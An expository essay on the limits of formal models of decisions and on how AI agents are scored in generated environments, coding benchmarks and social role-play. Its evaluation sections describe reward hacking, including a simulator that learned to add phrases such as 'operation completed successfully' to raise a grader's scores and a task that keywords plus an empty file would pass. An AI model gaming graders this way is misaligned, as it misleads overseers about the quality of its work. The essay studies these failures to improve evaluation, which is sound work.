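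A model that gives a prize a single utility can misrank bets when the prize's value depends on the event being bet on. Suppose Jones thinks a sunny summer and a wet one equally likely, and a convertible is worth 9 to him in a sunny summer and 3 in a wet one, or 6 on average. He can have either a ticket that wins the convertible if the summer is sunny or a raffle ticket with a 60% chance of winning it. A model that uses the average utility values the weather ticket at 0.5 × 6 = 3 and the raffle ticket at 0.6 × 6 = 3.6. But the weather ticket is worth 0.5 × 9 = 4.5 to Jones, so the model ranks the tickets in the wrong order. An observer who made the same simplification would conclude from Jones's bets that he thought a sunny summer 75% likely. Jones's choices could still satisfy all of Savage's axioms, so checking them for consistency would not reveal the error.

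Savage thought people were unlikely to be misled in this way, but admitted that his condition "seems incapable of verification without taking the grand world much too seriously". According to the encyclopedia entry *Savage, Leonard James*, Joyce avoids some of the difficulty by attaching utilities to propositions, such as "Jones wins the convertible and the summer is sunny". Expected utility then doesn't depend on how the modeller divides up the states. But Jones must still realise that the weather matters and give the convertible two utilities, one for a sunny summer and one for a summer that isn't sunny.

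The level of detail causes more trouble for theories that allow extra caution about risk. In Lara Buchak's theory, an agent can replace the probability of getting at least a given utility with a smaller number, such as its square. With squaring, a gamble with equally likely utilities of 0, 1 and 2 scores (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 5/9. If the modeller merges the two lower outcomes into one and gives it their risk-weighted value of 1/4, the score falls to 4/9. Buchak therefore applies the theory only to complete outcomes. Thoma and Weisberg object that no option is free of risk at that level, since even someone guaranteed a million dollars may have a miserable life. One of the theory's main attractions was that it allowed an agent to prefer a sure million to a risky chance of five million. In Thoma and Weisberg's main model of this uncertainty, that agent switches to the gamble, which scores 0.900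 against 0.887 for the sure million.

Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argues that Savage had good reason to limit his theory to small worlds. The axioms require choices to be consistent but don't require beliefs to be accurate. To make her beliefs consistent, a person must imagine everything she might learn, work out how she would respond, and revise her first judgements until they fit together. She can do this for a game, which Binmore counts as a small world almost by definition, but not for science or finance. If something happens whose implications she never examined, she may reasonably rethink the whole problem instead of updating her old probabilities.

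In *Savage Revisited*, Shafer (1986) regards small worlds as things people construct. On this view, an expected-utility analysis is an argument by analogy that compares a decision with a gambler's choice in a pure game of chance. The calculation itself can't show whether the analogy is good.

None of this is a reason to give up probabilities for another method. Greco (2023) argues this in *The small world's problem is everyone's problem* against supporters of Conviction Narrative Theory, who think people use stories to choose under deep uncertainty. He accuses them of a double standard because they fault probabilistic methods for failing in the grand world but praise their own theory for how it handles small ones. A story about making an omelette can also leave out the possibility of salmonella, just as a decision table can.

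### Unlikely and unlisted

Suppose the man's model had included salmonella with a probability of 0.1%. His neighbour then mentions that several hens are ill, and such illness is fifty times as likely if the egg is contaminated as if it isn't. Bayes' rule raises the probability of salmonella to about 5%, and he throws the egg away. If the model doesn't include salmonella, the news can't raise its probability, and he can use the news only to decide between "good" and "rotten".

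Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, call this condition limited awareness. They count a person as aware of a possibility if she could take it into account in her decision without further evidence or reflection. Someone who has forgotten a possibility therefore has limited awareness, as does someone who lacks the concept. In one of their examples, a conservationist considers releasing a moth to eat prickly pear, an invasive cactus. Her model covers whether the moth will eat the cactus, but not whether the moth will become a pest itself. Australia released such a moth in the 1920s, and it worked, but some other species introductions went less well.

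Awareness can grow by refinement, which splits a possibility already in the model, such as dividing "good" eggs into those with and without salmonella. It can also grow by expansion, which adds a possibility incompatible with everything listed so far. For example, the sixth egg might be made of china, like the ones people put in nests to encourage hens to lay.

A modeller could try to prepare for this by listing "something else" as a state, and some philosophers think a rational person would always do so. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that she could make sense of all the other ways the world might be when she can't say what they are. Such a state would also be hard to use in a calculation. Even if the man gives "something else" a probability of 5%, he has no basis for deciding whether throwing the egg away would be better or worse than keeping it in that case.

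Once somebody does think of a new possibility, the old probabilities have to make room for it. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø propose a rule called reverse Bayesianism:

P(A) / P(B) = P⁺(A) / P⁺(B)

Here A and B are incompatible possibilities that the person already took seriously, and P and P⁺ are her probabilities before and after her awareness grew. If the man gives the china egg a probability of 10%, "good" falls from 80% to 72% and "rotten" from 20% to 18%, so their ratio stays at four to one.

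The rule is plausible here but fails in other cases. Steele and Stefánsson discuss an example from the philosopher Anna Mahtani, in which someone is about to toss a fair coin. You think the tails side of a coin always shows a lion, so you give "heads" and "lion" 50% each. Then you realise that some coins have Stonehenge on that side instead. "Heads" should stay at 50%, but "lion" should fall, perhaps to 40%. The ratio of "heads" to "lion" then rises from 1 to 1.25, although you have done nothing irrational. "Lion" and "tails" were equivalent in the old model, so you need to know about coins to tell which of them should keep its probability.

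In another example from Steele and Stefánsson, your partner says she will be working late, but that evening you see her enter your best friend's house, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Someone then suggests that they might be planning your birthday party, which had not occurred to you. An affair should now seem less likely relative to a warm friendship, even though you had already considered both. A defender of the rule could divide this into two steps, in which you first add the party to the model and then change the ratios in response to evidence. Steele and Stefánsson reply that the second step has no motivation, which seems right because you have received no new evidence about the evening.

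They accept that the rule may hold in the restricted setting that Karni and Vierø consider, but doubt that any general rule exists. They also argue that people can expect their awareness to grow without knowing what they will become aware of. For example, anyone who proposes to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight has reason to expect effects that nobody has thought of, and therefore to start with something reversible.

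### What an action leaves unchanged

A robot that made omelettes would also need to know what its actions do. In 1969, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes tried to describe actions in formal logic and found that they had to state what each action leaves unchanged as well as what it changes. To prove that one person could telephone another, they had to add that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. With 100 actions and 200 facts, a program might need nearly 20,000 such statements, most of them trivial, such as "washing a saucer does not change the number of eggs". The need for all these statements is the original, technical form of the frame problem.

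One remedy is to assume that facts stay the same unless something changes them, but in 1987 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott showed that simple versions of this assumption can fail. In their example, someone loads a gun, waits and then fires it at a victim. The logic can't rule out a history in which the gun becomes unloaded during the wait and the victim survives, because this history contains no more changes than the expected one, in which the gun stays loaded and the victim dies.

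Raymond Reiter published a solution for a wide class of problems in 1991. It uses one statement for each fact:

fact holds afterwards ⇔ the action makes it true, or it held before and the action does not make it false

For instance, the saucer is dirty after an action if the action was breaking an egg into it, or if it was already dirty and the action was not washing it. The 200 facts now need only 200 statements. Later work dealt with indirect effects and simultaneous actions, so logicians have largely solved the technical problem. An MDP doesn't have the problem in this form because its transition function specifies the whole next state, including whatever stays the same. But Reiter's statements are correct only if they list every action that affects each fact.

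McCarthy also described the qualification problem, which is that an action can depend on endlessly many conditions. Turning the key starts a car only if, for example, there is fuel in the tank, the battery is charged and nobody has pushed a potato up the exhaust pipe. Logicians usually deal with this by letting a program assume that nothing abnormal has happened unless it has evidence otherwise.

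A model can use probability to account for failures without listing them. If it gives the car a 99% chance of starting, the other 1% covers dead batteries and potatoes in the tailpipe. This works as long as all the failures have similar consequences. If one of them fills the garage with fumes, a model in which every failure only makes the driver late for work will lead to bad decisions.

### How to tell which facts matter

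In 1984, Daniel Dennett described a wider problem with a story about three robots. The first has to rescue its spare battery from a room where the battery and a time bomb are on the same wagon. It pulls the wagon out without realising that the bomb will come along. The second robot is built to work out the side effects of its actions, and the bomb explodes just after it has proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. The third has to separate relevant effects from irrelevant ones, and it is still listing effects to ignore when its bomb goes off. Reiter's method would not save this robot, because a short description of what changes doesn't determine which changes are worth thinking about.

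Hubert Dreyfus raised a similar objection to AI in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). Bettors usually consider things like a horse's age, past results and jockey. But the result may depend on whether the horse is allergic to goldenrod or the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. Dreyfus thought people notice when such facts matter because they have bodies, needs and a shared way of life, not because they consult a list.

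The relevance argument can be set out like this:

1. Almost any fact could matter to some decision.
2. A formal model contains a limited number of facts.
3. A system that acts in many kinds of situation therefore needs some way to select the relevant facts in each one.
4. An explicit rule for selecting them has to start from facts about the situation, such as "the hens are ill".
5. Something has to select those facts as well, and a further rule would need facts of its own.
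6. So explicit rules can't do all the selecting.

The first premise is hard to deny, since nobody would think to list goldenrod. The second is true of any finite model, though a system may be able to add facts as it runs. The fourth and fifth lead to a regress only if every selection depends on an explicit rule. People don't seem to select facts that way, so the argument does not rule out a machine that has learned what to notice. Dreyfus later accepted that neural networks avoid explicit rules, but he doubted that they would generalise as people do unless they had similar bodies and needs.

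Large language models are the best reply to that doubt. They learn from an enormous amount of text, in which people mainly mention what matters to them, and nobody gives the models a list of relevant facts. A current model will mention salmonella when someone asks about raw eggs from a neighbour's hens, and it will point out the bomb on Dennett's wagon. Dennett's story is in the training data, but these models also handle new variants of it. For everyday situations, the claim that a machine needs a human body to notice what matters now looks wrong.

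The evidence is more mixed when language models have to write the relevant facts into a formal model. In earlier examples, a simulated arm's fingertip moved as if the arm had no joints, which a better procedure largely corrected, and a robot pressed dangerously hard on a patient while scratching an itch. The language models involved could presumably have explained how elbows work or why crushing an arm is bad, but they did not reliably include such facts in the code.

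### The Knightian blindspot

The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where the odds are known, from uncertainty, where nobody can put a number on them. In 2025, Joel Lehman and colleagues argued that machine learning has a "Knightian blindspot", because its main formalisms leave out futures that differ in kind from anything anticipated. An MDP has a fixed set of states and actions, and the agent learns to do well on average within them. According to Hamidi and Deacon, who support the argument, this formalism excludes Knightian uncertainty by definition. They say evolution copes with such uncertainty by continually producing new forms of life and ways of living, as well as improving existing ones.

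However, evolution involves heavy losses, which limit how far it can be copied. Most species that have ever lived are extinct, and populations often survive an unexpected change only because some members happen to be suited to it while others die. A home-care agency can try several ways of scheduling visits, but it can't accept that kind of loss among its clients.

Researchers have also brought some of this uncertainty into the mathematics. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes an agent that chooses between two gambling machines. The first pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown and possibly hostile mechanism picks new probabilities at every step, so past results don't reliably predict future ones. The agent chooses the machine with the better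 worst case, which is the second, because its chance of paying out is always at least 0.4. It does so even if the first has paid out more often, since the mechanism could be making that machine attractive only to lower its chance of paying out once the agent switches. This gives the agent a precise way to act without knowing the odds, but somebody still has to list both machines and the range for each.

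Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*, let the list of states grow. When their agent reaches a state it has never encountered, it adds the state to its model and starts with the average value of the states it already knows:

V(new state) = (1/n) Σₛ V(s)

where n is the number of known states. The agent then revises this estimate as it learns. They prove that its average loss per episode, compared with the best policy, shrinks towards zero. Once the number of episodes is large, a hundred times as many cut the guaranteed limit on that loss to about a tenth.

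The proof relies on the "homeland condition", which holds that unknown states are very probably worth no more than the average known state. The agent also returns to the same starting point after every episode, so no discovery can destroy it. It must also recognise when a state is new, so a contaminated egg that looks like a good one would not lead it to add anything to its model.

Neither method helps anyone think of a possibility before encountering it, which is where broad knowledge is most useful. Steele and Stefánsson mention the first hydropower plant in Iceland, built in 1904. The people who chose it over coal did not consider the climate, although nineteenth-century scientists had discovered that human activity could change it. An adviser who had read everything available in 1904 might have made the connection, and a language model is close to being such an adviser today. But nobody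 could have learned of the theory of relativity by reading in 1880, because nobody had thought of it yet. Lehman and colleagues' argument is strongest for possibilities that nobody has thought of. It is hard to estimate how many decisions depend on such possibilities, because nobody can list the ones that matter now.

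## Turning office and software work into scored environments

Language models contain a lot of information about what matters in ordinary work, but developers still have to score the models' work to train them to do it. An agent built on a language model receives text, calls tools such as an email program or a command line, and receives the results. Training it takes thousands of tasks that a program can run and score without a person watching. Writing one task by hand takes hours, so developers now use language models to write them.

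### A task, some tools and a list of checks

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClawEnvKit*, describe a system that builds tasks for agents like OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that handles a person's email, calendar and files. They define an environment as E = (P, M, C). P is the task in plain language. M is the set of tools, together with a log of every call the agent makes. C is a list of checks cᵢ, each of which gives a result between 0 and 1 and has a weight wᵢ. The weights add up to 1, and the basic score is

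completion = Σᵢ wᵢ cᵢ

This definition doesn't include states or transitions. From the agent's side, the possible states are practically endless, because emails, tool results and its own earlier messages can contain any text. On the server, the state is just the contents of a few databases that imitate services such as Gmail. Li and colleagues deliberately leave the states out so that a language model can write a task, its tools and its checks without working out how every action changes the databases. Some checks test whether the agent made its calls in the right order, which is recorded only in the log, so the score isn't a Markov reward over those databases either.

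The system first splits a user's request into actions, objects and constraints. A language model then writes the environment, and a validator rejects it if any of those parts is missing or if a safety rule forbids something the checks require. Li and colleagues produced 1,040 environments this way for about $80 in model fees.

Most of the 15 types of check look for a call in the log, a word in the agent's final text or a file on disk. One type has a language model score the work against a written rubric, and in tasks that use the mock services it can carry at most 55% of the weight. The full score is

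safety × (0.8 × completion + 0.2 × robustness)

Safety is 0 if the agent does something forbidden and 1 otherwise. Robustness is the share of injected errors from which the agent recovers. The log is a strength of this design because an agent gets no credit from it for an email it only claims to have sent.

### Scoring a complaint

Suppose Ada's daughter complains to the home-care agency that the worker left after twenty minutes without reading the hospital letter. A task based on this complaint could use ClawEnvKit's mock helpdesk, customer database and email. The instruction could be "Look into this complaint, reply to the daughter and resolve the ticket", and a safety rule could forbid changing the client's record.

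| Check | Weight | What earns the points | Poor work that earns them too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the client | 10% | A search of the customer database | Ignoring what the search finds |
| Reply | 15% | An email to the daughter's address | Replying before reading the complaint |
| Apologise | 15% | The word "sorry" in that email | "We are sorry you feel that way" |
| Close the ticket | 20% | Setting its status to "resolved" | Closing it with nothing resolved |
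| Handle it well | 40% | A language model's score for a polite, accurate reply with a next step | Promising a longer visit that nobody has booked |

One agent sends a smooth apology, closes the ticket and gets 0.5 from the language model, so its completion is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Another reads the record, tells the daughter that the agency will ask the worker what happened, and leaves the ticket open until the worker answers. The language model gives it 0.9, but it doesn't get the points for closing the ticket, so its completion is 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.76. If both recover from every injected error, the first agent scores 0.84 and the second 0.81.

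No check measures whether the worker had a good reason to leave, whether Ada wanted her daughter to know about the letter, or whether other clients are getting rushed visits too. The checks also don't depend on whether the daughter believes the reply or whether anyone reads Ada the letter. The run ends when the agent stops, so it doesn't include next week's visit. Where these things compete with the checks, the theorem on omitted attributes applies. A designer who thinks of one can often add it with little work, for example by planting three similar complaints in the helpdesk and rewarding an agent that mentions them.

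The published tasks have similar gaps. In one, the agent must restore a database corrupted by a crash. Checks for five keywords in the agent's report, such as "journal" and "integrity", carry 45% of the weight. Another 5% depends on whether a file with the right name exists, and a language model awards the remaining 50%. An agent that used the five keywords and created an empty file would get a completion score of 0.5 even if the language model gave it nothing. The task has no mock services and so no injected errors, which means robustness defaults to 1 and the final score would be 0.6, above ClawEnvKit's default threshold of 0.5 for counting a task as solved. Another task requires a status report and deducts points if it contains the word "deleted", so a report that said "nothing was deleted" would lose points.

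Li and colleagues looked for valid solutions that the checks had scored too low by inspecting all 52 runs in which an agent made at least ten tool calls and scored below 0.4. They found none, and in 43 of those runs the agent had used a wrong parameter name. Finding cases like the empty file would require inspecting high-scoring runs in the same way.

The score also depends on the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its turns. With the same model, average scores ranged from 53% to 69% across harnesses. The agent being scored is therefore the model together with its harness.

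### Environments that a model predicts

ClawEnvKit's databases are simple, but they are real programs. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, replaces the program with a language model that predicts what the agent would see next:

ôₜ₊₁ = f(c, o₁…oₜ, a₁…aₜ)

Here c describes the set-up, and the o's and a's are the observations and actions so far. The simulator makes its predictions without a database, so if the agent deletes a file, the simulator has to infer from the earlier text that the file should be missing from the next listing.

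The simulator covers seven domains: web search, the command line, software engineering, Android phones, web pages, desktop computers, and tool calls through MCP, a common standard for connecting models to software. It represents screens as text. Its training drew on more than ten million records of agents interacting with real systems. The model first learned to continue such records, along with professional texts on subjects such as law and medicine. It then learned from 7,094 examples in which reasoning about what should happen comes before the prediction. Finally, it went through reinforcement learning, with a reward that combined a language model's rubric scores and exact programmed checks in a ratio of nine to one.

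On 2,170 held-out steps from real systems, the larger simulator averaged 58.7 out of 100, compared with 54.7 for the model it started from and 58.3 for GPT-5.4, the best of the other models tested. Every model was weakest at imitating web search, where the best score was 37.8. Of the five qualities the rubric covers, factual accuracy scored lowest, which suggests that the simulators reproduce the form of a response better than its content.

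Simulators are still useful for training agents. After a smaller agent was trained in 4,000 simulated office-assistant environments, its score outside the simulator rose from 65.4 to 69.7 on Claw-Eval, a benchmark written by people, and from 47.9 to 55.0 on another benchmark. With an ordinary Qwen model as the simulator, the scores were 66.7 and 47.8, so the simulator's special training mattered. On search tasks, an agent trained with the simulator reached 50.3%, against 45.6% for one trained with a live search engine.

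The team's use of the simulator explains that surprising last result. Unlike a live search engine, the simulator took instructions, so the team could have it return incomplete results to make the agent keep looking, or invent a fictional world where the agent had to search because it couldn't answer from memory.

The way people clean a learned simulator's training data partly determines what the simulator leaves out. The team dropped recordings of phone, web and desktop sessions that ran into server errors or CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to block bots. They also removed steps in which the screen didn't change, usually because the system was slow. This was reasonable, because a model trained on those steps learns to copy the previous screen whatever the agent does. But a simulator trained on the remaining data has seen few clicks that do nothing, so an agent trained inside it may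 never learn to wait. Instructions can reintroduce failures, but only those that somebody thinks to request.

The simulator also has to fill in whatever the set-up doesn't specify. When it predicts details it couldn't know, such as which version of a program is installed, the grading accepts any plausible answer. That is fair for a version number. In the complaint task, however, the client's record is also a detail of this kind. A simulator that wasn't told about the promise to read the letter would write a plausible record without it, and the agent would learn to handle plausible complaints. The team found that the benefits of simulated training shrink when the set-up lacks detail. (Simulating the daughter's side of the conversation brings difficulties of its own.)

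### Code that passes and code that people accept

Software is a good place to compare scores with human judgement because many projects have maintainers who review each proposed change, or patch, and decide whether to merge it. Most coding benchmarks instead score a patch by running tests that came with the original human solution.

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, compared test results with human review on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the agent's patches by hand and found none good enough to merge.

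| Problem | Patches that failed the tests (11) | Patches that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function wrong or missing | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of quality | 64% | 50% |

The tests separated the patches by whether they worked. In other respects, the patches that passed were about as bad as the ones that failed, although four patches are too few to say much. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes to repair a patch that had passed. The original tasks had taken maintainers 1.3 hours on average, so the agent's work could still have saved time. Both projects also have unusually high standards, and METR made little effort to improve the agent's performance.

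A larger study answers some of these objections. METR (2026) had four maintainers from three projects review 296 AI-written patches for tasks in SWE-bench Verified, then a standard benchmark. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and the maintainers didn't know which patches were AI-written. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a 34% approval rate becomes 50%. Even after this correction, approval rates were about 24 percentage points below the automated scores. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

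Some of the rejected patches had bad style, but others didn't fix the problem or broke something else in the project. METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of better work, since each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally revise the patch after a first review.

By then OpenAI had given up on the benchmark. According to Epoch AI's page on SWE-bench Verified (September 2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions. METR had found few wrongly rejected solutions. Maintainers would have accepted a patch that failed the tests in only one of the 27 issues it checked. Both findings could be right if the audits covered different problems. Either way, the score could be too high because the tests missed bad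 work or the model had memorized the answer, and too low because the tests accepted only one particular solution.

### Grading by a maintainer's standards

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark around the maintainer's decision whether to accept a patch. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe how more than 20 maintainers spent over 40 hours on each task, turning their standards into a rubric. Some items are blockers, and a patch that fails any of them scores zero. Ordinary tests check whether the code works. The agent's own tests must fail on the original, broken code, which shows that they test something. Other checks limit which files the agent may touch, and a language model reviews the patch's style and design.

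One task asks for a single function that prints every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The output is correct, so a test of it would pass. But if somebody later changes where the function sends warnings, only the first line will go to the new destination, and the maintainer made this a blocker. Catching this problem needs a grader that can read code.

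The maintainers also test their own rubrics. Each writes a lazy solution that ought to fail, a valid but unusual one that ought to pass, and four more that ought to get different scores. Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer false passes than on SWE-Bench Pro, a rival benchmark. This is Cognition's own figure, and outsiders can't easily check it because the company keeps the tasks private so that models can't train on them.

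Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) is stricter. It has 43% more blockers per task and puts more weight on thoroughness, such as fixing a bug everywhere it occurs when the request mentions only one place.

| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
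| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it reported a score of 49.1% on the new version. The first and last models in the table are about 10 points apart on the older version and 28 points apart on the new one. Someone choosing between them on the older scores would have badly underestimated the difference on larger, vaguer jobs.

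The scores give some evidence that SWE-2's improvement is not mainly specific to Cognition's test, even though Cognition also trained the model. *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) explains that Cognition made it by training Kimi K3 further. SWE-2 beats Kimi K3 by 5.8 points on the older version of the test and 6.2 on the newer one, so stricter grading did not shrink the improvement.

### Where model graders go wrong

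A language model used as a grader can be misled by the text it grades. While the Qwen team was training its simulator, the simulator began adding phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" to its predictions. These raised the grader's scores without making the predictions more accurate. In response, the team graded predictable content on exact matches and kept the programmed checks as part of the reward. They also hid the simulator's reasoning from the grader, because it could contain more claims of this kind.

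Graders may also share blind spots. The Qwen team compared three language models as graders and found that they ranked the simulators almost identically, with correlations between 0.92 and 0.99, although some were stricter than others. This agreement suggests that random error was small, but all three could still miss the same thing. They could also compare each prediction with the real system's response, whereas a grader judging a reply to Ada's daughter would have no correct version to use.

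Even when a person applies it, a rubric covers only what its author thought of and reflects only that person's standards. METR's maintainers rejected almost a third of the human patches that their own projects had accepted, so a rubric written by one maintainer would probably fail some work that a colleague would merge.

On balance, a rubric combined with hard checks is a better test of software than hard checks alone, because maintainers reject patches that lack the qualities the rubric adds. Using the same rubric as a training reward is riskier, because training reinforces whatever raises the score, including behaviour that exploits the grader's mistakes, which a model would encounter only by accident during a test.

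### Whether the gap is shrinking

Models are getting better at the things that tests used to miss. On the 100 hardest tasks in the first version of FrontierCode, the best score in June 2026 was 34.3%. By October the best score on version 1.1 was 54.6%, though the revision makes the comparison rough. In METR's reviews of earlier models, failures similarly shifted from code that didn't work towards code that worked but was badly written.

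It is less clear whether the gap by which automated scores exceed human approval has narrowed. In METR's 2026 study, maintainers' approval rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated score, which would mean the gap was widening. But the standard error was 5.5 points, and when METR kept only models that led the field when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and the benchmark graded by tests alone. Repeating the blind review on patches that pass FrontierCode 2.0 would show how much of the gap the new graders have closed.

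Office work is harder to check, because nobody has to approve a reply to a complaint the way a maintainer approves a patch. An agency could ask experienced complaint handlers to review agents' replies without knowing who wrote them. It could also ask Ada's daughter a month later whether anything had changed, but that is too slow for a training run that scores thousands of replies a day.

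## Social situations: other minds, norms and meaning

An agent that answers a complaint from Ada's daughter has to guess what she wants, which may be an apology, an explanation or a longer visit next week. An ordinary MDP can represent her only as it would traffic, through the probabilities of what follows each action. Some researchers have therefore included other people's aims in the agent's reward. Others use language models to simulate the people.

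### Another agent's reward inside the agent's own

Tejwani, Kuo and colleagues (2022), in *Social Interactions as Recursive MDPs*, give an agent two kinds of goal. A physical goal concerns the state of the world, such as moving a log to a tree. A social goal concerns what another agent wants. In this "Social MDP", an agent i that interacts with an agent j receives

reward of i = reward for i's own goal + w × (i's estimate of j's reward)

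A positive weight w makes i help j, a negative one makes i hinder j, and a weight of zero leaves an ordinary MDP. Suppose leaving Ada after twenty minutes is worth 3 to the care worker, and staying to read the hospital letter is worth 1. The care worker estimates that leaving is worth 0 to Ada and staying is worth 4. She will stay if 1 + 4w is more than 3, which means w is above 0.5.

Agent i can't see agent j's goals, so it starts by giving every goal in a list equal probability and updates those probabilities from what j does. But j may be reasoning about i in the same way, so the modeller limits the depth of this reasoning to avoid an infinite regress. A level-0 agent has no social goals. A level-1 agent has social goals but assumes that the other agent is at level 0, a level-2 agent assumes that the other is at level 1, and so on. Every calculation therefore ends with a level-0 agent,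 which is modelled as an ordinary MDP.

A single weight can express only helping and hindering. Tejwani, Kuo and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Rich Social Interactions Into MDPs*, extend the model to five interactions taken from microsociology, the study of face-to-face encounters. (The extension has the earlier date because the first paper's conference published its proceedings the following year.)

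| Interaction | Added to i's own reward at level 1 | Added at level 2 and above |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | j's estimated reward | The same |
| Conflict | Minus j's estimated reward | The same |
| Competition | Minus j's estimated reward | Plus j's estimated reward if j seems to be cooperating or exchanging, minus it if j is competing or in conflict |
| Coercion | i's own reward a second time | i's own reward a second time, plus j's if j is cooperating, minus j's if j is in conflict |
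| Exchange | Not possible | j's estimated reward and a small extra share of j's physical goal, if j wants to exchange too |

The experiments used two simulated robots that push an axe, a log and a bucket around a ten-by-ten grid. The robots had either the same physical goal or different ones, and each had one of the five social goals or none, which makes 72 scenarios. The robots swapped objects when both had the exchange reward and a swap was useful, although nobody had programmed them to. Twelve people watched videos of all the scenarios, and their most confident label matched the intended interaction 82% of the time. They did best on conflict (95%) and cooperation (93%), and worst on coercion (72%) and competition (62%). The model also labelled the videos and was right 73% of the time, compared with 46% for an older method. Its confidence had a correlation of 0.78 with the raters'.

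That is a good result for a few lines of algebra, but the formulas only loosely match what the words mean. At level 1, competition and conflict have the same reward, and the reward for coercion just counts the agent's own goal twice. At level 2, an agent that competes with a helpful partner has the same reward as one that cooperates with it. None of the formulas for coercion represents a threat or what the other agent was entitled to refuse.

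A robot rewarded for cooperating helps with whatever the other agent is doing, even if it is harmful. Tejwani, Kuo and colleagues, in *Zero-Shot Linear Combinations of Grounded Social Interactions with Linear Social MDPs*, fix this by tying each social goal to a physical one, so that a robot can help someone dress while preventing a fall. They state three assumptions: all agents know the full list of possible goals, they can see everything except each other's minds, and no interaction can change anyone's goals. The last assumption rules out persuasion, which makes up most of a coordinator's phone call to an angry relative.

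A different problem is that the reward can leave out a promise. If Ben would enjoy company as much as Ada would enjoy having her letter read, a cooperative worker's reward is the same in both homes, even though leaving early would break a promise only in Ada's.

### Role-play with a score

*SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) takes the other approach. It places two language models, or a model and a person, in a shared scenario and gives each a character and a private goal. There are 90 scenarios and 40 characters. On each turn a player can speak, gesture, act physically, do nothing or leave, and a conversation lasts at most 20 turns. In a home-care version, the daughter's private goal might be to get the agency to admit fault, and the coordinator's might be to keep the family as clients without offering extra visits.

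Formally, this is a partially observable game. The state consists of the task and the conversation so far, and the transition function only adds the latest action to the record, so nobody has to list insults, apologies or promises as states. A grader reads the conversation afterwards and scores each player on seven dimensions. The table gives the correlation between GPT-4's scores and people's scores when models were playing. The examples are invented.

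| Dimension | Range | Correlation with people | In the complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0 to 10 | 0.71 | The family stays with the agency |
| Financial and material benefits | −5 to 5 | 0.62 | The agency pays no refund |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | 0.56 | The daughter trusts the agency more |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | 0.45 | The player talks like a real coordinator |
| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | 0.33 | The coordinator learns what happened |
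| Social rules | −10 to 0 | 0.33 | The coordinator doesn't blame Ada |
| Secrets | −10 to 0 | 0.22 | Other clients' details stay private |

GPT-4 judged fairly well whether a player achieved its goal, but it judged rule-breaking poorly and often gave higher marks than people did on rules and secrets. The overall score is a simple average, so a coordinator who tells a lie that gains three points on the goal and loses two on social rules comes out ahead. This trade-off appeared when people played against GPT-4 on 20 hard tasks. They averaged 5.95 on their goals to GPT-4's 4.85, but lost 0.6 points on social rules, where GPT-4 lost none.

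Researchers soon used these scores for training. *SOTOPIA-π* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) trained a small model on conversations, some played by GPT-4 and some by the model itself, that GPT-4 had rated highly for goal completion. *Sotopia-RL* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) scores individual remarks. After a conversation ends, GPT-4o judges how much each remark contributed, and the remark's reward is that share multiplied by the final score. The method then averages each remark's rewards for goals, relationships and knowledge. Both teams also asked people to score goal completion on the hard tasks.

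| Study | Model | Language model's score | People's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4, untrained for the task | 5.89 | 5.25 |
| Wang and colleagues | Small model after training | 5.71 | 4.29 |
| Yu and colleagues | Trained by the earlier method | 6.84 | 5.41 |
| Yu and colleagues | Trained on goal rewards only | 7.21 | 5.80 |
| Yu and colleagues | Trained on all three rewards | 7.81 | 5.89 |

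In the 2024 study, training brought the small model almost level with GPT-4 when GPT-4 did the grading, but human raters still put it nearly a point behind. The training did help, since people also rated the model higher than before on believability, relationships and social rules. Yu and colleagues argue that their gains are not reward hacking, because they hold up with five different partners, five different graders and human judges. That makes it unlikely that the model learned to exploit one particular grader. But the improvement over the earlier method was only about half as large in human ratings as in GPT-4o's. Adding the relationship and knowledge rewards raised the scores GPT-4o gave by 0.60 and the scores people gave by 0.09.

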